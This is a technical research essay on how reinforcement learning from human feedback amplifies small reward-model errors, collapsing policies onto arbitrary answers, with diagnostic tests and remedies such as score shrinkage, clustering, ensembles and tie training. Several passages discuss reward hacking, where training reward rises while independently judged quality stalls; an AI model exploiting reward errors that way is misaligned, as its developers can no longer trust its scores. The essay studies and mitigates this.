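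OpenAI examined the rewards used in training by comparing answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Training applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to those prompts, which can happen when a policy uses the same weights for all prompts.

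OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning. Many of the examples used for GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Such fine-tuning changes the reference model, so a KL penalty in later training would help preserve the habit instead of restraining it.

Suppose each round of training reached its target distribution, which then became the reference model for the next round, with the same reward. Each round would add gap/β to the log-odds, so n rounds would produce the same policy as a single round with a KL weight of β/n. OpenAI reused only some of its models' answers, so the effect was presumably weaker than in this simplified case.

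OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still showed the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

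The case is good evidence that training can amplify a spurious preference until users notice it, but it doesn't establish that a near-tie was the cause. OpenAI writes that it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, and the preference was systematic across most datasets. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured creature words. OpenAI doesn't report how large the reward gap was, what KL weight it used, or whether people found the answers with and without creatures equally good. Some users who had chosen a playful personality may have preferred the goblins.

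### Changing the reward and β under control

The closest to a full test so far is *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues made known changes to a reward model and measured how policies responded. An earlier study with the same setup, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), found that policies acquire different habits under different reward models, inventing specific details under one and deflecting questions under another. Those reward models differed in more than their seeds, and invented details make an answer worse, so the habits did not arise from near-ties.

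Wang and colleagues trained copies of one reward model on the same 5,997 pairs of answers, in the same order and with the same seed. Only the labels differed between copies. They altered the labels to raise or lower the score for features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries, except in a placebo copy that kept the original preferences. They then continued training six partly trained policies of 1.7 billion parameters, separately with each of eight altered reward models and with the placebo, for a total of 54 runs.

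Before the runs, the researchers scored sample answers with the placebo and with each altered reward model. They predicted each alteration's effect from how strongly each feature varied with the change in score among answers to the same prompt. They set aside two of the eight altered reward models because answers under them kept getting longer until many reached the length limit. For the other six, the predictions gave the right direction in all 20 cases where they were consistent across the starting policies. The predictions also explained 82% of the variation in how much headers, list markers and length changed.

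Another 18 runs varied β. In half of them, the reward model scored answers higher for headers, bold text and list markers, and the rest used the placebo. The table shows how many more of these elements per answer the policies in the first group used than those in the placebo group.

| KL weight β | Eventual increase | Steps to reach 63% of it | Initial increase per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
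| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |

The initial rate hardly depended on β, which agrees with the mirror-descent formula. Under that formula, the eventual increase should be inversely proportional to β, at least for small changes, so cutting β to a quarter should have quadrupled it. Instead, it was only 1.9 times as large. Wang and colleagues fit all three curves by adding about 0.0065 to β, as though something else in the training also limited how far the policy moved. They suggest finite step sizes or update clipping as possible causes.

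This extra restraint would do little for near-ties. If it applied to single answers in the same way, a policy trained at β = 0.0025 would behave as if β were 0.009. A reward gap of 0.1 would then produce odds of about 67,000 to 1 instead of e^40 to 1. In either case, a user would almost always see the same answer. The restraint is also unreliable. A later test found a restraint of 0.0029 when the reward for formatting rose and none when that reward fell.

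The study also indicates roughly how large accidental changes in a reward model can be. Retraining shifted scores by about 0.07, on the scale used in training, for features the researchers had not meant to change. At their usual β of 0.005, a gap of that size gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1 in the target distribution. Some of these shifts may have been side effects of the intended changes, but they occurred even though the seed and data order stayed the same.

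### The missing experiment

Wang and colleagues did not vary the reward model's seed, and they counted features across many answers without recording which of several equally good answers the policy came to favor. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies on four public reward models at two KL weights, but measured benchmark accuracy.

A full test would train several reward models on the same data with different seeds, then use each to train large language models at several values of β and with several policy seeds. The prompts would need answers that people had judged equally good. Researchers would record how often each policy gave each answer. If fixed noise in the reward model determines which answer a policy favours, that answer should often change with the reward-model seed but not with the policy seed, and its share should grow as β falls.

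Each combination would need several runs with different policy seeds, because results can vary widely between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, reports three training runs for each of two reward objectives. One measure of the trained model's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the second. The runs under the first objective differed from one another by more than the two objectives' averages did, so comparing a single run of each could have shown either objective scoring higher.

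A small version of this experiment looks feasible. The 54 runs by Wang and colleagues took about 770 GPU-hours. Testing four reward-model seeds, three values of β and four policy seeds would take 48 runs, or roughly 680 GPU-hours at the same model size and length of training. Runs at low β would need to be longer, and models of the size that companies deploy would need far more compute.

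## How can collapse onto noise be told from sharpening toward better answers?

Training logs look the same in both cases. The reward rises, the entropy of the policy's answers falls, and a few answers become highly probable. Suppose that on one prompt the quality of the reference model's answers has a standard deviation of 0.51, and the reward model scores them perfectly. On another prompt, quality has a standard deviation τ of only 0.1, and the scores contain fixed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Both sets of scores have the same spread, since √(0.1² + 0.5²) is about 0.51. The formulas for normally distributed scores therefore give both prompts the same reward gain, KL divergence and loss of variety at every KL weight β.

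At β = 0.25, the average score rises by (τ² + σ²)/β = 1.04 on each prompt. The KL divergence from the reference model is (τ² + σ²)/(2β²) = 2.08 nats, which leaves about an eighth of the effective number of answers. On the first prompt, the whole gain is in quality. On the noisy prompt, quality rises by only τ²/β = 0.04. Of the 2.08 nats there, 2 come from selecting on noise and 0.08 from selecting for quality, which alone would have left 92% of the effective number of answers.

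A program that checks answers can help tell the two apart. Lochab and colleagues divide each correct answer's probability by the total probability of all correct answers, which gives a distribution over correct answers alone. If a policy asked for a champion names six champions and two other players equally often, dropping only the two wrong names lowers its entropy but leaves this distribution unchanged. Dropping five of the champions as well would put all of the distribution's probability on one name. The measure shows whether correct answers have disappeared but not why, and most open-ended prompts have no such checker.

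### Scoring the answers with another reward model

A reward model not used in training should give very different results on the two prompts. If its errors are independent and it uses the same units, it will measure a rise of about 1.04 on the first prompt and 0.04 on the noisy one, or 4% of the apparent gain. With errors of the same size, confirming a rise as small as 0.04 would take about 1,300 answers from each policy, spread over similar prompts, to bring the standard error down to 0.02. A much smaller sample is enough to show that most of the apparent gain on the noisy prompt is not real.

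Errors shared by both reward models can hide collapse onto noise. If half the variance of the noise were common to both, the second would show a rise of (0.01 + 0.125)/0.25 = 0.54, although quality had risen by only 0.04. The second reward model should therefore come from a different pretraining run, and preferably from different preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model. PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which answers got worse as KL divergence grew.

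An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues left it unclear whether training had improved the model's answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO and with a related algorithm, RLOO. The training reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with GRPO and 15.6 with RLOO. On separate test prompts, a different reward model scored the original model at 1.17, the GRPO policy at 1.32 and the RLOO policy at 1.28, with standard errors of about 0.1. RLOO's higher training reward did not come with a higher test score than GRPO's, and neither policy's test gain over the original model is clearly different from zero. We can't tell from these scores how much of the training gain was real, because the two reward models use different scales and scored different prompts.

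When two judges score on different scales, the direction in which their scores change is more informative than the size of the change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training on a judge's verdicts about lists of criteria, compares the training judge with a stronger one. A constant bias shifts all of the stronger judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make them fall while the training score rises. A bias that depends on content can do this. For example, if the stronger judge underrates answers with lists, its scores will fall as the policy writes more of them, whether or not the lists help.

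If a policy is collapsing onto noise among equally good answers, its quality as scored by judges outside training should stay flat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a plateau with weak training judges, where the training reward kept rising while a reference panel's score levelled off. The paper also proposes a warning signal, computed from the policy's own log-probabilities, that tracked the panel's score. Those probabilities may therefore contain more information than their entropy does, at least about errors in judging criteria.

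### Retraining the reward model

If the winning answer leads only because of the random seed, retraining the reward model on the same data with a new seed should often produce a different winner. Developers can test this by rescoring existing answers, without training a new policy. If six answers are equally good and each is equally likely to come first, the chance that five independently trained reward models all rank the same one first is (1/6)⁴, or about 1 in 1,300. With only two answers the chance is 1 in 16, so agreement among five models on a single pair is weak evidence that the lead isn't due to the seed.

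If the same kind of output keeps winning across reward models, independent noise is ruled out, but the models may still share a bias. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summary policies for factual accuracy, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers under every reward model in the group. Policies trained on general summary preferences copied much more of the source text, regardless of the seed, even though the preference data favored copying only slightly.

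Comparing the scores more cleverly can't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove it by writing each judge's score as true quality q(y) plus that judge's error e(y), leaving out constants for the prompt. For any function h(y) that averages zero over the answers,

q(y) + e(y) = [q(y) + h(y)] + [e(y) − h(y)].

The right-hand side describes a world where the true quality and the error are both different, but every judge gives exactly the same scores. If five reward models all score jargon 0.2 higher, either jargon makes answers 0.2 better or all five models share the same error.

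Evidence from outside the group is therefore necessary, but an outside judge also makes errors. If developers subtract its scores from those of the reward models, its errors appear in every difference and look like a mistake that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors can remove this effect, but such judges are hard to find for open-ended work. The rankings of two judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

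### Comparing the gap with the scores' own noise

A reward gap deserves little weight if it is no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. They score each answer four times this way and compute the standard deviation. Treating the two errors as independent and normal, the probability that the true gap lies within a tolerance Δ is

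Φ((Δ − g)/s) − Φ((−Δ − g)/s),

where g is the measured gap, s is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.1 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. Then s is 0.28, and the higher-scoring answer has only a 64% chance of being better. Those are odds of less than 2 to 1, but the target distribution at β = 0.01 gives that answer odds of 22,000 to 1.

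Dropout can miss errors that are large and stable. Viswanathan and colleagues use a tolerance of 10 points for Skywork V1. If the dropout noise is modest, this tolerance correctly ties the doubles partners Strýcová and Hsieh, but it also ties Farah, a champion, with Sock, a wrong answer, and separates Farah from Djokovic. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that dropout measures uncertainty only approximately in reward models trained without it, as most are. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that it may also fail far from the training data, where different versions of a network can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training tends to move the policy into those regions.

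Rewording a policy's outputs can show whether it is being rewarded for style, another kind of noise. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) rephrased a trained policy's solutions to competition mathematics problems and scored them again. The drop in score measured how much of the gain in reward came from style, which was 43% for a Skywork reward model that scores individual steps of reasoning. The test would miss a bias toward a theme or a famous name, since rewording leaves these in place. It can also exaggerate the role of style if rephrasing makes a solution less clear.

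### Asking people and allowing ties

People can compare the winning answer with those that training suppressed. The suppressed answers have to be sampled from the reference model, because the trained policy hardly ever gives them. People should choose the winner if it is better, and call a tie or split evenly if it won through noise.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected suitable judgements from 25 people on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores agreed less well with people's ratings when the two answers were similar in quality. Noise of constant size would produce the same pattern, so the weaker agreement doesn't show that reward models make larger errors on close pairs. For example, if the noise in the scores had a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, perfect human ratings would correlate with the scores at 0.89 when quality had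 a standard deviation of 1, but at only 0.20 when it had a standard deviation of 0.1.

Even 25 votes are too few to settle a close case. If opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of the vote share is 10 percentage points, so a real 60 to 40 preference can easily look like a tie. It takes about 100 votes to separate 60 to 40 from an even split by two standard errors, and 10,000 to separate 51 to 49.

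Ties and split votes also need separate counts. Jiang and colleagues' measure of disagreement counts each tie as half a vote, so it has the same value when everyone is indifferent as when people are evenly split between two answers. Choosing one answer goes against half the people's preferences only when they are split.

### Sweeping β

If a reward gap reflects quality, lowering β should produce gains that an independent judge also sees. Developers can check this before training, because the estimate that Monteiro Paes and colleagues make from reference-model samples also works with a second reward model. For a policy that reaches the target distribution for reward r, the gain measured by a second reward r′ is

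Cov(r′, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

with the covariance and the average both taken over answers from the reference model. On the noisy prompt, an independent second scorer would give these results.

| KL weight β | Gain in the training reward | Gain in the independent score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

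Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 1.56 nats of divergence but raises quality by only 0.02. With perfect scores, a divergence of 2.08 nats would have raised quality by about 0.20.

A sweep can also begin with real improvement and end in noise, so the change between neighbouring values of β matters more than the total change. Suppose wrong answers score 1 point below right ones, and noise makes the scores of two right answers differ by 0.1. At β = 0.2, right answers are already favoured 148 to 1 over wrong ones that started out equally common, while the probabilities of the two right answers differ only by a factor of about 1.7. At β = 0.01, the odds between the two right answers are 22,000 to 1, and almost no wrong answers are left to remove.

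If a trained policy is much narrower than the target distribution for its β, sampling noise during training becomes a likely cause.

### Four causes and their expected results

| Test | Real quality gap | Fixed reward noise | Sampling noise with tied rewards | Skewed reference model with tied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with another reward model | Most of the gain remains | Little of the gain remains | No gain from the narrowing | No gain from the narrowing |
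| Retrain the reward model | Same winner | Winner often changes | Winner can change | Usually the same winner |
| Change only the policy's seed | Same winner | Same winner | Winner can change | Usually the same winner |
| Compare the gap with scoring noise | Gap well above the noise | Gap similar to the noise | No gap | No gap |
| Ask people, allowing ties | They prefer the winner | Ties or an even split | Ties or an even split | Ties or an even split |
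| Lower β | KL divergence and judged gain both rise | KL divergence rises, judged gain barely moves | Policy narrower than the target | Narrow before training, and at every β |

Real cases can combine these causes. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". Across many values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single answer. Most settled on "1", which was more likely before training. The target distribution includes some 2s, so the initial preference for "1" can't explain the collapse by itself. It probably gave "1" an early advantage that sampling noise and the training dynamics then enlarged.

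A shared bias can look like a real quality gap on almost every row of the table. Typicality bias, for example, comes from people's preference for familiar text, so other reward models and human judges may share it. Asking judges about specific qualities, such as correctness, would help more than asking which answer they like.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Independent scoring noise at three companies would be unlikely to push their models toward the same image, so a common cause is more plausible. That cause could be a skew in the pretraining data, a shared human taste or the merits of the metaphor, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

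### Does it matter which of several equals wins?

Suppose these tests show that a policy names Djokovic for no good reason. On one view this does no harm, since each user gets an answer as good as any other and the expected true reward stays the same. Consistency can even be useful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that a mathematics problem should always get the same result, though the method may vary. They warn that forcing variety into answers about history could make a model misrepresent events.

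Developers also break ties on purpose. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that a reward for accuracy alone makes short and long correct solutions equally good, and recommends a small length penalty so that only the concise ones remain optimal. Unlike reward noise, this penalty breaks the tie for a reason, but that makes no practical difference to someone who asks a factual question once.

The suppressed answers may also be easy to recover. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers, and they reject the claim that only new training methods can restore variety. Prompting helps users who know alternatives exist and think to ask for them.

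The opposing view considers many answers together. Jain and colleagues themselves list "Name one Spanish-speaking country" among the tasks where different correct answers are a meaningful kind of variety, and the Wimbledon question has the same form. In drug discovery, the harm from lost variety is easy to measure. GX-Chen and colleagues judge chemical language models by how many different promising molecules they find within a fixed number of expensive evaluations, so a repeated molecule adds nothing, however good it is. Lost variety also hurts exploration during training, because a policy that has dropped one of two equally good methods may later be given a problem that only the dropped method can solve.

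A further objection is that an apparent tie can hide strong disagreement between users. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that opposing preferences cancel when training averages them into one reward. If half the users strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, both kinds get the same average reward. A tiny scoring error then determines which kind everyone gets, and half the users consistently get the kind they like less. Jiang and colleagues worry about losing minority perspectives in this way, and about millions of people receiving similar ideas from different models.

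Researchers disagree about how much variety has been lost. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded that level because they responded to the same prompt. Overall, the same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of the similarity. Diversity scores can also overstate variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that prompts and training meant to increase diversity could raise the scores while concentrating the output further on teaching practices that were already overrepresented.

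Arbitrary tie-breaking therefore seems harmless when people are indifferent and need only one answer, but it is harmful when they want several answers or when the tie comes from averaging the preferences of people who disagree.

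## What reduces the amplification, and at what cost?

Developers who want a policy to keep several good answers can change the ratio of the reward gap to β, reduce the errors behind the gap, or train towards a different distribution. Raising β is the easiest option because it changes only one number, but it weakens every preference alike, including the justified ones.

### A larger β or smaller scores

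A short calculation shows how far to raise β. Suppose, as before, that the true quality of the answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the scores add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. An answer that scores s above the prompt's average owes part of its lead to quality and part to luck. For normal variables, the best estimate of its quality is s times the covariance of quality and score, divided by the variance of the score:

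E[quality | s] = s · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This estimate is also the right reward to train on when a developer can see only the scores. The reward enters the objective J only as an average over the policy's answers, so training on the estimates gives the highest expected J, measured in true quality.

Shrinking every score by τ²/(τ² + σ²) gives the same target distribution as multiplying β by 1 + σ²/τ². This multiplier is 2 when quality and noise have equal variance, and 26 when τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, as on the noisy prompt in the previous section. Training on the raw scores for that prompt at β = 0.25 raised quality by 0.04 with a divergence of 2.08 nats, so J fell by 0.48. With shrunken scores, quality rises by only 0.0015, the divergence is 0.003 nats, and J rises by 0.0008. The scores contain so little information about quality that the best policy stays close to the reference policy.

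The drawback of shrinkage is clearer when the scores are fairly good. With a thousand answers, τ = 1, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the raw scores raise average quality by 2.0 and leave 82 effective answers. Multiplying them by the correct shrinkage factor, 0.8, leaves about 200 effective answers but raises quality by only 1.6. J improves slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80. A developer who cares only about the quality of a single answer would prefer the raw scores, because shrinkage is optimal only for someone who values closeness to the reference model at the rate β.

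Developers can estimate the factor from two reward models. If the models' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores on answers to the same prompt equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), which would be 0.04 on the noisy prompt. Shared errors raise the correlation and make the estimated factor too small. If half the noise variance were common to both models, the correlation would be 0.52, and developers would multiply β by 1.9 instead of 26. The right factor also differs between prompts, so a single β will be too large for some and too small for others.

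Raising β and shrinking the scores lead to the same target at different speeds. Early in training, the speed depends on the size of the reward gap and hardly at all on β, so dividing the scores by 26 makes early learning 26 times slower, for real differences as well as noise, while raising β barely slows it. The original form of GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, so shrinking them all by the same factor has no effect.

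### Treating close scores as ties

Shrinkage reduces large and small gaps in the same proportion. Reward clustering, the method that Viswanathan and colleagues propose, removes small gaps and keeps the order of answers that are further apart. It needs no new training of the reward model. For each group of sampled answers, it works as follows:

1. Score each answer, and estimate the uncertainty of the score from four passes with dropout.
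2. For each pair of answers, compute the probability that the true gap lies within a margin Δ, using the formula in the previous section.
3. Merge answers into clusters, closest first, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a minimum p*.
4. Rank the clusters by average score, and give every answer its cluster's rank, a whole number, as its reward.

The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1, they used the 10-point margin together with a minimum probability of 0.8. Clustering can't correct an error larger than the margin, such as Farah's very low score on the Wimbledon prompt.

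In theory the gain can be large. Suppose answers come in two grades of quality, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of a quarter of the distance between the grades. By Viswanathan and colleagues' formulas, a threshold halfway between the grades separates good from bad answers 95.5% of the time and ties equal answers 95.6% of the time. If the raw scores are used instead, and differences smaller than a tenth of the distance between the grades count as ties, good and bad answers are separated 99.5% of the time, but equal answers are tied only 22% of the time.

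The measured gains on the Ties prompts of *RewardBench 2* are mostly smaller. The table gives results before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Accuracy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
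| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The main drawback, shown in the last column, is that clustering often groups a correct answer with a wrong one. A single such case is enough for a prompt to fail the accuracy condition. The improvement for Skywork V1 is also uncertain, because the paper reports a specificity of only 43.6% at the same setting of four passes in a separate test of the number of dropout passes.

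Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether clustering produces better policies by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real conversations. They used all four reward models, KL weights of 0.01 and 0.05, and three seeds for each combination. They tested the policies on instruction following, grade-school mathematics and the harder MATH problems, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of these and never worse by that much. It made training take about 15% longer.

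One standard deviation over three seeds is a lenient threshold for significance, and it can miss failures as well as exaggerate successes. With Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 with raw rewards to 33.4 with clustered ones. This did not count as significantly worse because one of the three clustered runs had failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. The failed policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, as did some policies trained on raw rewards.

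Raising β sometimes helped more than clustering. With GRM's raw scores, the average on MATH rose from 39.5 at β = 0.01 to 48.5 at β = 0.05. Clustering the scores raised the average to only 45.9 at β = 0.01 and to 49.0 at β = 0.05. The untrained model scored 47.2, so training at β = 0.01 made the policy worse at mathematics with or without clustering. All these results come from one base model and one training algorithm. The benchmarks also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the policy kept more of the equally good answers.

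Answers in the same cluster have exactly equal rewards, but sampling noise can still make a policy collapse onto one of several tied answers. With clustering, the answer the policy collapses onto may therefore depend on chance during training instead of the reward model's errors.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces their errors without shrinking real differences in reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if each reward model is correct on average and all rewards are bounded, training on the mean of n reward models gives a true reward that approaches the ideal at a rate of n^(−1/2). Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the upper bound on the shortfall from the ideal.

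That theorem concerns the loss of true reward, which is zero when the answers are equally good. The loss of variety depends on the noise that remains after averaging. Averaging n reward models with independent errors leaves noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n, so reducing it to β takes (σ/β)² models. With σ = 0.5, this is 100 models at β = 0.05 and 2,500 at β = 0.01. Five models would reduce the noise to 0.22, which at β = 0.05 is still 4.5 times β, above the freezing point of about 3.7 for a thousand answers.

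Real reward models also share errors. If the errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² · (1/n + ρ · (n − 1)/n).

If the judges' errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average approaches ρσ² instead of zero as the number of judges, n, grows. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). In their tests on real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, which also makes mistakes.

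Panels of judges also chose the best of 32 answers to grade-school mathematics questions. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average.

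Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar limit. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but averaging did not remove habits that every member rewarded. Using different pretraining runs takes more compute, and developers then have to run every member on every sampled answer. Averaging four dropout passes of a single reward model takes less compute, but it did not help in tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, where Skywork V1's specificity was 42.2%, compared with 42.4% for the raw score.

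### Training on ties

Errors that every reward model shares usually come from the preference data, so more data of the same kind won't remove them. Developers can instead add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a feature that should not matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose such pairs. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the implicit reward of answer y.

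Let m be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a tie. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the average loss is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is smallest at m = 0, where the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers. Its gradient is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie that the policy already treats as a tie has no effect, while one with a large gap has a strong effect.

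This suggests a way to choose ties with little extra work. Developers first train a policy on the ordinary comparisons, then measure m for each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest absolute values of m. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best rule that uses only these gaps, if the irrelevant features follow a normal distribution and the ties have only a small effect on training.

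They tested the rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depends on its price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random amount. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlate positively with quality in the training data but negatively in the test data. To make a tie, they copied the better hotel's profile and replaced those seven details with another hotel's. The second task paired safe and unsafe answers, and the safe answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test.

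With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. On hotels, accuracy was higher with 300 selected ties than with 750 random ones.

The method requires developers to know which features are irrelevant and to be able to change them without changing quality. The researchers could do this in the hotel task because they had defined quality themselves. But removing jargon from a medical answer may make it clearer or less precise, and wrongly labelling the two versions as a tie would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties. A tie also corrects only for the features that differ between its two answers, so the method does little about a random error that favours one particular champion.

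### Bounding the reward

Capping the reward also limits the damage. If every reward lies between 0 and B, training can change the log-odds between two answers by at most B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that the KL divergence from the reference model is then at most proportional to B/β. With B = 1 and β = 0.001, training can still shift the log-odds by up to 1,000, so the cap protects near-ties only if B is not much larger than β.

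How the scores fit within the bound matters more. Wang and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues (2025) with using a sigmoid function, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Passing scores of 5.0 and 5.1 through 1/(1 + e^(−r)) reduces the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.0006. At β = 0.01, the odds between two equally common answers fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 1.07 to 1. But in the middle of the range, the same gap of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.025, which gives odds of 12 to 1. A sigmoid works best when the near-tied answers are near the top of the scale, but there it also hides real differences between good and excellent answers.

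Wang and colleagues ask which bounded reward is best for the user when the reference model is biased. They conclude that answers above a quality threshold should get the maximum reward, B, and answers below it should get 0. The threshold equals the average quality of the resulting policy's answers. This rule is meant to widen some reward gaps. In their example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Training on those values at β = 1 raises the neutral answer's share to 23%, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

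The rule often fails to protect near-ties, even though all answers above the threshold tie exactly. Suppose the reference model names the six Wimbledon champions equally often and ArmoRM's scores count as the user's values. At B/β = 1, the threshold is about 0.062, so Djokovic and Halep both get the full reward. Once B/β exceeds about 2.7, the threshold rises above Halep's score and only Djokovic gets the full reward. At B/β = 10, Djokovic is 22,000 times as likely as each of the others. The rule treats the scores as the user's true values, so it favors the highest score however small the lead.

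Wang and colleagues applied a relaxed version of the rule to methods that guide a fixed model while it writes. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as those of competing methods more than 66% of the time on average. The study did not test trained policies or measure whether the model could still produce different, equally good answers.

### Giving every good answer the same probability

The remedies so far change the reward and accept whatever target distribution results. GX-Chen and colleagues choose the target first and work out the reward that produces it. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for a good answer and an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Answers below the threshold keep their scores. Every answer y at or above it gets the reward

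r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Putting this into the formula for the target distribution cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same target probability, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)/Z. Small reward gaps between good answers no longer affect the target, and neither do differences in their probability under the reference model. This also removes the effect of typicality bias among these answers. The change takes two lines of pseudocode and needs no separate measure of diversity.

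One test rewarded a model equally for "1" and "2". Ordinary training almost always collapsed onto one number, but many MARA runs produced both with nearly equal probability. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter chat model were mixed. The researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, because a learned reward has no natural cut-off.

| Training method | Score from a second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
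|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Individual answers can be equally probable without covering a wide range of ideas. MARA improved the wording measure and the independent score, but variety of meaning stayed below its level before training. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty shows a fairly clear gain over RLOO. In one of the drug-discovery tests, MARA found 6,834 promising molecules and the standard method found 6,569, but MARA's fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 against 67).

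The threshold brings back some of the original problem. If a thousand answers are equally good, noise determines which of them make the top tenth. The method also discards every real difference above the threshold. A percentile taken from the policy's own samples rises as training removes the lower-scoring answers, so the policy could keep narrowing. Another problem is that the formula gives a bonus to text that has low probability under the reference model. At β = 0.01, an answer whose log-probability is 100 nats below the anchor's gets a bonus of 1. Fluent but unusual writing may deserve that bonus, but strange text that the reward model has overrated can get it too, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

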